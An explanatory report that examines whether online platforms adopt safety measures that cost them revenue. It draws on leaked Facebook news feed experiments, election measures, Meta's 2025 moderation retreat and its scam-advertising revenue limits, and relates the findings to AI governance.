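# Do technology companies regulate themselves when it is costly? Evidence from online platforms and what it implies for AI governance

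## What costly self-regulation means and how it can be observed

A company regulates itself when it sets and enforces limits on its own conduct that no law requires. Large online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube do a lot of this. They write rules about what users may post and what advertisers may promote, and they pay staff and build software to apply the rules. Much of this work pays for itself, since few people want to spend time on a site full of spam. But sometimes a safety team tests a fix and finds that it works but lowers revenue, and the company has to decide whether to ship it.

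Like online platforms, companies that develop advanced AI write many of their own safety rules and must decide whether to adopt safeguards that delay a product or make it less appealing. Platforms have faced this decision for longer, and leaks and lawsuits have revealed in some detail how some of them made it.

### How a platform earns money

Most social media platforms charge their users nothing and sell advertising instead. In 2023, advertising brought in about 98% of revenue at Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and 77% at Alphabet (Google and YouTube), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025). Platforms run instant auctions among advertisers for space on a user's screen. The winner pays either for each click or a set rate for every thousand times the ad appears.

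Both kinds of payment tend to grow with engagement, the measured use of a product (time spent, visits, comments and shares). When users spend more time on a site, the operator can show them more ads. More clicks and comments also give the operator more data about each user, which helps it target the ads.

Platforms influence engagement mainly through ranking, the automated ordering of what each user sees. Software uses a user's past clicks, likes, shares and searches to predict what they will respond to, and puts it near the top. It can also demote an item, which means showing it lower down without removing it. Trust and safety teams, which Meta usually calls "integrity" teams, write the rules against abuse and build the systems that catch it, and their aims can conflict with those of growth teams. The Congressional Research Service cites studies suggesting that platforms favor posts that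 stir strong emotions, whether or not the posts are true. A fix that demotes such posts shows users less of what keeps them scrolling.

Meta reported revenue of $201 billion and operating income of $83.3 billion for 2025, so a measure costing 1% of revenue would take about $2 billion a year. Company leaders also present engagement to investors as a sign of success. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg began by reporting 3.64 billion daily users and "all-time highs in engagement" on Facebook and Instagram.

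### Section 230 and the Digital Services Act

The most important US law here is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) traces the law to a 1995 defamation suit against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's posts because it moderated its bulletin boards. CompuServe, a rival that screened nothing, had faced a more lenient standard. This difference gave websites a clear incentive to stop moderating.

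Section 230 removed that perverse incentive. The law does not treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what other people post, and it protects platforms from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the immunity does not cover federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or content that the platform helped to develop, and lawsuits over flawed product design have had mixed results. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Repeal would not automatically make platforms liable, because a plaintiff would still need another law that prohibits the conduct.

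The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. Actual fines have been much smaller, and the largest up to July 2026 was €550 million, against the shopping site AliExpress, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). Fines can still lead a company to act. After a €200 million penalty, Temu, another shopping site, produced a corrective plan that the EU accepted, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

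### When a company adopts a safety measure

A simple rule makes the cases comparable. A company adopts a measure when

C < pF + R + V

- C is the cost of the measure. Lost revenue usually dominates, but C also covers staff, engineering and any retaliation the measure provokes, for instance from politicians whose posts it affects.
- p is the chance of a penalty that the measure would avert, and F is the size of that penalty, so pF is the expected penalty.
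- R is the revenue the company would otherwise lose as users, customers and staff leave. Advertisers count as customers.
- V is what the company's leaders will pay for reasons of their own, such as conscience or pride in the product.

All of these are the leaders' own estimates at the time of the decision, and they may be wrong. Costly self-regulation means that the company adopts the measure even though C exceeds pF + R, so only V can explain the decision.

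This is narrower than the usual idea of self-regulation. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021), in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, count an action as self-regulation even when an implicit threat from a regulator prompted it. From what they call a small and exploratory sample, they conclude that self-regulation may work best alongside a credible threat of government rules. In the terms above, such a threat raises pF. The resulting measure may be excellent, but it doesn't show what the company would have done without the threat. The same is true of what Minow and Minow call "audited" self-regulation in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* (2023), where a government lets a private body write and enforce rules and then reviews the results. Their case for voluntary standards rests partly on companies' desire for public trust, and trust that keeps customers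 belongs under R.

Suppose that a platform has a filter that blocks fraudulent ads but costs $100 million a year in lost sales. Without the filter, the company would face a 5% chance each year of a $400 million fine, an expected loss of $20 million, and would expect to lose another $30 million a year as defrauded users leave. The filter therefore prevents $50 million a year in expected losses, which leaves a net cost of $50 million. Leaders who care only about profit will leave it off. Other leaders will switch it on only if they value it, for its own sake, at more than that net cost.

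| Invented case ($ million a year) | C | pF | R | V needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filter, 5% chance of a fine | 100 | 20 | 30 | more than 50 |
| Full filter, 25% chance of a fine | 100 | 100 | 30 | none |
| Weaker filter, 5% chance of a fine | 20 | 10 | 20 | none |

In the middle row, a regulator has become more active, and the company ships the full filter even if nobody in charge cares about fraud. In the bottom row, engineers have weakened the filter so that it catches only the crudest scams. This version pays for itself, and the company can truthfully announce a new measure against fraud. Someone who sees only the press release can't tell these cases apart.

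Section 230 keeps p low in the United States for many of the harms that users do to one another, while the DSA is meant to raise both p and F. Where American law does reach a platform, F can be very large. Meta has booked a reserve for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). The penalty is more than a third of the $64.6 billion in revenue that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter of the year.

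Informed people disagree most about R. Gowder (2023), in *The Problem of Platform Self-control*, argues that a site full of harassment and threats will eventually drive away its users and advertisers, so a company that tolerates them is usually acting against its own interest. He calls this a failure of self-control, in which executives give up a long-run gain for a few extra clicks or to avoid a fight with powerful politicians. If he is right, much safety work isn't costly in the sense defined here, and a company could gain by binding itself in advance to enforce its own rules. But Cusumano and colleagues point out that some platforms' revenues and profits soared while their reputations suffered. One explanation is network effects, since people who distrust a platform still stay because the people they know are there. The two views are compatible, because Gowder expects users to leave suddenly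 and unexpectedly. Such a loss is hard to forecast, so managers can easily leave it out of their calculations.

V can be negative, for example if leaders dislike a measure for political reasons. It can also vary between people in the same company, so it matters who decides. A safety team may value a fix very highly but have no power to ship it. Gowder draws on press reports and the accounts of former employees to describe routine differences between the Facebook staff who applied the rules and the senior managers above them.

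### From announcement to persistence

When people say a company acted on a problem, they can mean at least four things. The company may have announced a rule, adopted a measure by building it into the product or into staff instructions, enforced the measure against users and advertisers who bring in money, or kept the measure after public attention faded.

Most of C falls on the later stages. An announcement costs almost nothing and may reassure users and regulators immediately, but the company may not follow through. OnlyFans, a subscription video site, announced a ban on pornography in 2021 and dropped it within a week. It is harder for outsiders to tell when a company has adopted a policy but doesn't fully enforce it. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data to choose its own-brand products, but employees exploited loopholes to do so anyway. According to a BBC investigation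 recounted by Gowder, OnlyFans had a written policy of giving more popular accounts more warnings before shutting them down, which meant it applied its rules least strictly where enforcement would have cost it most.

Persistence is the most informative stage. Once journalists and legislators move on, p and R tend to fall while C stays roughly the same. If the company still keeps the measure, V is a plausible explanation. If the company drops it, the most likely explanation is that outside pressure had kept it in place, although companies also retire measures that didn't work. Twitter whistleblower Peiter Zatko alleged something close to the first kind of withdrawal when he reported that executives had turned off protections against spam bots because the company rewarded them for growth in active users.

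### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Outsiders cannot observe V directly, so researchers have to infer it from what a company did and from estimates of C, p, F and R. They get most of their evidence from people who selected it for a purpose.

Leaked documents are often the best evidence of C, because they can contain the company's own forecast of what a fix would cost, written by employees who did not expect outsiders to read it. But leaks over-represent failures, because an employee who has watched executives reject a fix has a reason to copy the memo, while hardly anyone leaks documents about a fix that shipped without an argument. A memo may also record one team's proposal but omit why someone senior rejected it. Leaks also cover some companies much more than others. Gowder, writing at the end of 2022, notes that only Facebook had had such a huge leak, and he sees no particular reason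 to think its internal conflicts were unusual.

Whistleblowers who testify supply context that documents lack, and legislators can ask them follow-up questions. But a whistleblower has usually seen only one part of a large company and may have left it on bad terms.

Court exhibits can include documents a company would never have published, because a judge can order it to hand them over, and the company gets to answer. But plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging pages, so their exhibits also over-represent failures. American courts have produced fewer of these exhibits than one might expect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a law professor's testimony that judges dismiss most Section 230 cases before plaintiffs can obtain any evidence, so harmful practices come to light mainly through whistleblowers and congressional investigations. The committee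 was arguing for repeal, but the neutral Congressional Research Service also records scholars' view that Section 230 makes dismissals quicker and more certain.

Company statements are biased in the other direction, because companies have reason to publicize their sacrifices but not their refusals. Comparing the number of known refusals with the number of known sacrifices therefore does not show how often companies do either. Evidence deserves more weight when it runs against the interest of whoever supplied it, as when a company's own test shows that a fix it rejected had worked, or a plaintiff's exhibit records an expensive fix that the company shipped.

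Those tests are valuable evidence in themselves. A platform can switch a measure on for a random group of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's, which gives a much cleaner estimate of the effect on engagement than any outsider could produce. But the tests are usually too short to capture long-term effects. A test that runs for a few weeks picks up the fall in clicks, which is part of C, but misses the users who would have left in disgust two years later without the measure, whose retention is part of R. A company that relies on such tests will therefore tend to overestimate the net cost of safety measures. The company also chooses which results to publish.

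Outside audits and regulators' investigations depend less on the company's goodwill, and they can follow a problem over time. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk of scam ads and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across four annual assessments (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). However, regulators investigate where they already suspect a breach, so their findings are not a fair sample of a company's conduct. A preliminary finding also comes before the company has answered it.

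Comparing a company's conduct across countries comes closest to isolating the effect of law. The company has the same leaders everywhere, so V is presumably the same too, while p and F change at the border. If a company offers a safeguard only where a law demands it, pF is the natural explanation. For example, Meta's commitments to the EU on easier reporting of illegal content concern EU users of Instagram and Facebook, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. But C and R can shift along with the law, because a user in one country may bring in far more advertising money than a user in another, and legislatures tend to act where the public is already angry. A worldwide launch is also ambiguous. Once engineers have built a tool to satisfy one regulator, extending it to other countries may cost very little,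 and the company may do so even if its leaders don't place much value on safety.

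## Facebook's news feed, 2018 to 2025: safety fixes that reduced engagement

Facebook's news feed provides some of the clearest evidence of how safety measures affect engagement, because employees tested many of their fixes on live users and recorded the results. Outsiders know about these tests mainly through Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the company's Civic Integrity team. In 2021 she disclosed internal documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what US companies tell investors. The collection contains more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. Facebook replied that a "curated selection" out of millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about the company, Fortune reported. This is a good reason not to use the collection to count how often Facebook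 rejected safety fixes, but a weaker reason to doubt the result of any particular test.

### The 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over videos and articles from professional publishers. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying it would reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

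Staff also wanted the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article based on the documents. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The fear of losing users belongs under R, the revenue a company would lose as users leave.

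Facebook turned the idea into a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. So a significant comment from one stranger to another earned 9 points, whether it was friendly or angry. Facebook chose these weights in little over a month, partly by asking 69,000 people which kinds of interaction they found meaningful.

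Whether MSI hurt Facebook is less clear than Zuckerberg's announcement suggested. Facebook (2018) reported that time spent had fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day at the end of 2017, or about 5%, but this came from an earlier decision to show fewer viral videos, as Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reports. Facebook had accepted a real loss of engagement, but investors could easily overlook it because revenue for the quarter still rose 47% on the year before, helped by higher revenue per ad.

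Accounts of MSI's effects differ. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined as predicted, while comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a 2019 internal note crediting MSI with gains in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed. Both may be right, since people could have spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. Either way, the company got much of what it wanted commercially, so MSI is a poor example of costly self-regulation.

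As a side effect, the formula rewarded arguments, which generate many long comments, as much as friendly conversations. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was spreading furthest. A Facebook researcher checked and found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. European political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own attacks, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion from the company's data. They also noted that misinformation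 and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

In Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, an executive argued that polarization had been rising in the United States for decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where many people use social media. This is a fair reply to people who blame Facebook for the state of American politics, but it does not address the data scientists' narrower claim that the ranking formula rewarded outrage. That claim could be true even if Facebook's effect on society as a whole were small.

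### Downstream MSI and the limit on what a fix could cost

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health content (posts about politics, social issues or medicine) reduced the spread of false posts. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

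In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other content. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a measure of what was good for users, and was now using it to limit which safety fixes could launch. Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed that a fall in MSI meant a worse product, in which case he was not knowingly trading safety for money. But his own staff had spent those two years documenting why MSI was a bad guide to users' interests.

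Restricting the fix to civic and health content also weakened it, because software first had to recognize a post as civic. The software often failed to do this in many countries at risk of violence, according to Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test. The plan was to remove downstream MSI from all content for some users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, and to compare this with two ways of slowing reshares. Facebook was already making broader changes in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, where the danger was greater. These are also small advertising markets, so lost engagement would have reduced revenue less.

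Staff also proposed demoting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author, and estimated that this could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen said that Facebook refused because the change would have left less content on the platform, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company did use this kind of demotion, but sparingly, because it affects harmless posts as well as false ones. In August 2021, after criticism over the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of engagement-based measures for such topics had come to outweigh the benefits.

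### "P(Bad for the World)" and the costless version of a fix

Another set of experiments shows how a limit like Zuckerberg's could shape a fix before any executive had to reject it. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described the experiments in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, using a summary staff had posted internally.

The team asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be called bad. The team then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the feed. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results were good except for this fall in "sessions", which "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team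 demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved the second version.

Facebook had, in effect, shipped as much of the fix as it could without reducing sessions. The team appears to have withdrawn the stronger version itself, so a count of executive vetoes would miss this case. It is hard to say how large a sacrifice Facebook declined to make, because Roose and colleagues do not report how much sessions fell.

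Osborne told them that no news feed change is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that their sources had no power to make such decisions. The first claim may well be true, but time spent can decide the outcome without being the only factor considered.

Some safety fixes did not cause the feared loss of engagement. From 2017, Facebook's news feed ranking gave an angry-face reaction the weight of five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Staff proposed cutting the weight that summer, but the worldwide change was blocked at the last minute, apparently out of reluctance to treat one emotion differently from another. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020, more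 than a year after the proposal. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

Facebook did not adopt every fix that staff expected to have little effect on engagement. Some pages built large audiences by reposting material that had already gone viral, which staff called "manufactured virality". They accounted for 64% of the views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. At a meeting in April 2020, staff told Zuckerberg that demoting these pages would not reduce visits or likes, although some researchers thought it might lower MSI. After hearing his feedback, staff set the idea aside in favor of projects with a "clearer integrity impact", according to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*. A company spokesman said that early results had shown no significant benefit and that researchers were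 free to continue. Zuckerberg approved several other proposals at the meeting, including one to demote posts in response to a user's own feedback.

### Fear of political backlash

Other fixes ran into trouble because of whose posts they would affect. Retaliation by politicians counts toward C in the rule from the previous section, just as lost clicks do. But Facebook had to guess how politicians might retaliate, whereas it could measure a fall in sessions within weeks.

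The clearest early example is "Sparing Sharing", a 2017 proposal to reduce the influence of hyperactive users, some of whom were on Facebook for up to 20 hours a day. These users were far more partisan than average. The far right also had a larger network of accounts and publishers in the United States than the far left, so even neutral rules against clickbait tended to affect conservatives more. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief and a former aide to George W. Bush, objected that the proposal would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved it but cut the weighting by 80%, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team had championed the proposal, left within the year, frustrated by what he saw as executives' narrow focus on American politics. He said proposals like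 his did not mainly affect conservatives in other countries.

Kaplan said he had been trying to bring discipline to the process, and a former marketing director who helped design the review agreed that engineers had gone somewhat too far after the 2016 election. The two kinds of motive could also overlap. A team working on polarization in 2018 described some of its ideas as "antigrowth", and Kaplan reportedly called such efforts "paternalistic".

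By 2020 the political objections were more explicit. Roose and colleagues report that policy executives vetoed "correct the record", a tool for telling users they had interacted with false news, for fear that it would mostly notify people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments, in groups but not on pages, after policy staff concluded that doing so on pages would mainly hurt right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed both accounts. He said the first tool had worked less well than hoped, and that using the second on pages would have let trolls reduce a page's reach by filling it with abuse.

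Some tools quite plausibly worked poorly. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, by Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, examined the removal of vaccine misinformation, a policy Facebook did enforce, and found no fall in overall engagement with antivaccine content. But in an internal Facebook note, an employee alleged that policy staff had regularly secured exemptions from misinformation penalties for publishers who were "sensitive" or likely to retaliate, and that in the United States these publishers were almost always conservative. Weak tools can't explain those exemptions, and a larger fine for neglecting misinformation wouldn't necessarily help if the company mainly worries about what the government will do to it for acting.

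### The 2020 election measures

Facebook spent months preparing emergency "break glass" measures for a disputed US election. Several days after the vote, as false stories about discarded ballots spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of a publisher's journalism. This made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages on the left and right less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", although nobody yet knew how it would affect the time people spent on Facebook. Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

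Outside researchers Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later measured some of the effect in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, using a Facebook dataset on views of news links and outside ratings of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, and the improvement lasted until early March 2021. Facebook had introduced 63 temporary changes and has not published the exact timing or effect of most of them, so outsiders cannot tell which ones worked. The comparison has no control group, and a surge of election rumors may have hidden part of the benefit.

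In its 2021 memo, Facebook defended the reversal by comparing the measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood. One measure limited any live video that software flagged as possibly about the election, including many ordinary videos. Facebook left some measures on through February and decided to keep others permanently, such as no longer recommending political groups. Bagchi and colleagues, however, cite employees who said the company had dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth. The evidence does not show which account is right. Facebook disbanded the Civic Integrity team in December 2020, while false claims about the election result were still circulating, and after the Capitol riot it hurriedly restored protections it had removed. One of these cut the maximum ranking weight of a live video from 600 to 60.

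Academics working with Meta tested whether related changes would make people less polarized, using consenting users for three months around the 2020 election. One experiment removed most reshared posts. Clicks and reactions fell, which supports the staff's view that reshares increased engagement, but polarization did not measurably change and users learned less news, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Another experiment removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. This cut users' exposure to those sources by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured changed, including belief in false claims.

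These results support Facebook's case, but the treatment was mild. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the second experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day, and that the emergency measures had already cleaned up those feeds. Experiments on individual users also cannot show what happens when a ranking rule changes for everyone and publishers adapt to it, as the Polish party said it had done.

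### Meta's retreat in January 2025

Facebook kept its program against misinformation for about eight years after the 2016 election. On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on Community Notes, which volunteers write. It would also limit automated filters to illegal and severe violations and drop some rules on speech about immigration and gender. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) reports that Meta also, less publicly, told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation. Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

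Zuckerberg called the change "a trade-off" between leaving up bad posts and removing good ones (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Meta's Announcement*, 2025). EFF (2025), a digital rights group critical of automated moderation, partly agreed. It welcomed the admission that filters make many mistakes and noted reports that they had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But demoting a post leaves it up, so the risk of wrongful removal is less of a reason to stop demoting posts.

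Political pressure is the most likely explanation for the timing. Weeks earlier Brendan Carr, the incoming head of the Federal Communications Commission, had accused Meta of joining a "censorship cartel" and raised the prospect of a government review (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But Zuckerberg had told a Republican committee chairman in August 2024, before the election, that he regretted some past moderation, so he may also have believed in the change. Meta may also have gained commercially, since it began recommending more political content at about the same time. XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* reports that, according to Meta's press office, the switch to Community Notes applied only in the United States. That limit is consistent with fear of the US government, but equally with fear of fines under the EU's Digital Services Act.

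The most detailed measurement since then is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments on 100 members of Congress. Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million items in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, and the group reported that threats had quadrupled, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). But the number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so threats increased less as a share of comments.

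| Comments on 100 members of Congress | Six months before | Six months after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate therefore became about 70% more common per comment, but bullying did not become more common. Members of Congress still received four times as many threats in total, and the total is presumably what matters to them. The group labeled the comments using language models that it estimated were about 79% accurate, which leaves a lot of room for error when only around one comment in a hundred is abusive. A new president also took office at the start of the later period, so the change in moderation may not explain the whole increase. Meta questioned the conclusions and said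 its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

There is less evidence on misinformation. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes a French study with the news agency AFP, which found that fact-checks reduced engagement with false posts. The study compared fact-checked claims with similar ones that AFP had left unchecked, sometimes for lack of time or firm evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Community Notes reduce resharing once they appear, but Rizoiu writes that they typically appear after a post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged them an inadequate substitute for fact-checking.

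## Scam advertising at Meta: ceilings on lost revenue, and compliance where the law required it

In the news feed tests, employees measured how many visits and comments a safety fix would lose, and outsiders can only guess what those were worth. The cost of blocking scam advertising is easier to see because scammers pay Meta for their ads. Meta's staff estimated in dollars what the company would lose by turning them away, and some of those estimates have leaked.

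In November and December 2025, Reuters published articles on scam advertising at Meta that draw on four years of documents from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the articles. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. That is probably true, as it is of most leaks, but many of these documents are forecasts that staff wrote for managers who had to use them for planning.

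### How the ad auction treats a suspected scammer

Before an advertiser enters one of Meta's auctions, software estimates the chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Reuters reports that Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%.

A high threshold protects honest businesses from the software's mistakes. If the estimates are accurate, one in ten advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent is innocent. But a 95% threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser is about as bad as leaving 19 scammers in business (95 to 5). That ratio is hard to defend if victims' losses count, and much easier if only Meta's do, because Meta keeps earning money from the scammers it doesn't ban.

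In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids" for some advertisers below the threshold, which make a suspected scammer pay more to win an auction. For example, a suspected scammer might bid $12 for a thousand views, a shoe shop $10 and a bank $8. In a simplified auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The penalty discounts the scammer's bid, so the scammer has to bid more to stay ahead.

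| Invented auction for 1,000 views | Winner | Meta receives |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Scammer | $10.00 |
| Scammer's bid discounted by 10% | Scammer | $11.11 |
| Scammer's bid discounted by 25% | Shoe shop | $9.00 |
| Scammer banned | Shoe shop | $8.00 |

With the smaller discount, the scammer's $12 bid counts as $10.80 and still wins, but the scammer pays more. With the larger discount, the bid counts as $9 and the shop wins. A penalty can therefore raise or lower Meta's revenue, depending on the size of the penalty and the other bids. Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue, which would mean Meta accepted a small loss.

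In this example, banning a scammer who was paying $10 costs Meta only $2, because another advertiser takes the space for $8. Meta's revenue from scams therefore overstates what it would lose by removing them. The size of the gap depends on how many honest advertisers want the same space at a similar price.

Meta also counts strikes against advertisers that break its rules. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud only after flagging it at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Large advertisers run far more ads, so they will collect more strikes at the same rate of error. That is an innocent reason to allow them more strikes, but it doesn't explain Meta's treatment of Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's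 ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more. Meta said it later cut ties with the company.

### What Meta earned from banned ads and what it was willing to lose

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods and services. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to give it. Meta also said that fraud brought in less than 10% of its revenue, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. That could be true even if the original estimate were right, since it covered gambling and other banned products as well as fraud.

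Because the estimate covered rule-breaking ads, it may also have missed scams that Meta's rules didn't prohibit. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included offers of fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". It seems safest to treat $16 billion as a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

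Staff also made a narrower estimate, that Meta showed ads with clear signs of fraud about 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

Meta's staff compared revenue from scam ads with the likely penalties. According to a document from November 2024, scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Another document put the expected penalties at up to $1 billion, which Meta would earn from these riskier ads in less than two months. In terms of the rule for adopting safety measures, staff thought p was close to 1, since they regarded fines as certain, but F was small.

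This comparison somewhat exaggerates Meta's incentive to keep these ads, because other advertisers would buy part of the space. But even if Meta expected to pay $1 billion in fines every year and could avoid all of it by removing the ads, the savings would cover the lost revenue only if honest advertisers replaced about 86% of the $7 billion. The forecast also predates the $25 billion privacy penalty in New Mexico, which may have changed what Meta's leaders expect from American courts.

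The November 2024 document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, and not to voluntarily vet advertisers more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Meta then limited how much revenue its own enforcement staff could cost it. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Zuckerberg's 2020 instruction to the news feed team, not to launch a fix with a "material tradeoff", had been less precise. If banned ads still brought in 10.1% of revenue, they were worth about $9.1 billion over those six months, so the limit equaled about 1.5% of the revenue from banned ads. The limit also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked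 by mistake.

Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's words suggest that staff treated it as one. However, Meta could not have met its own targets if every dollar of banned advertising it removed counted against that ceiling. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from banned ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone is 2.8% of revenue, almost 19 times the ceiling. The ceiling may have counted only losses that other advertisers would not replace, or Meta may have expected other teams to make most of the reduction. Either way, Meta planned to reduce scams while controlling how quickly it lost the revenue. One document from 2025 records a worry that abrupt cuts could upset the company's business projections.

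The targeted cut is also smaller in dollars than as a share of revenue, because Meta's reported revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. If the share from banned ads fell from 10.1% to 7.3% over that period, income from those ads would fall from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion, or by about 12%.

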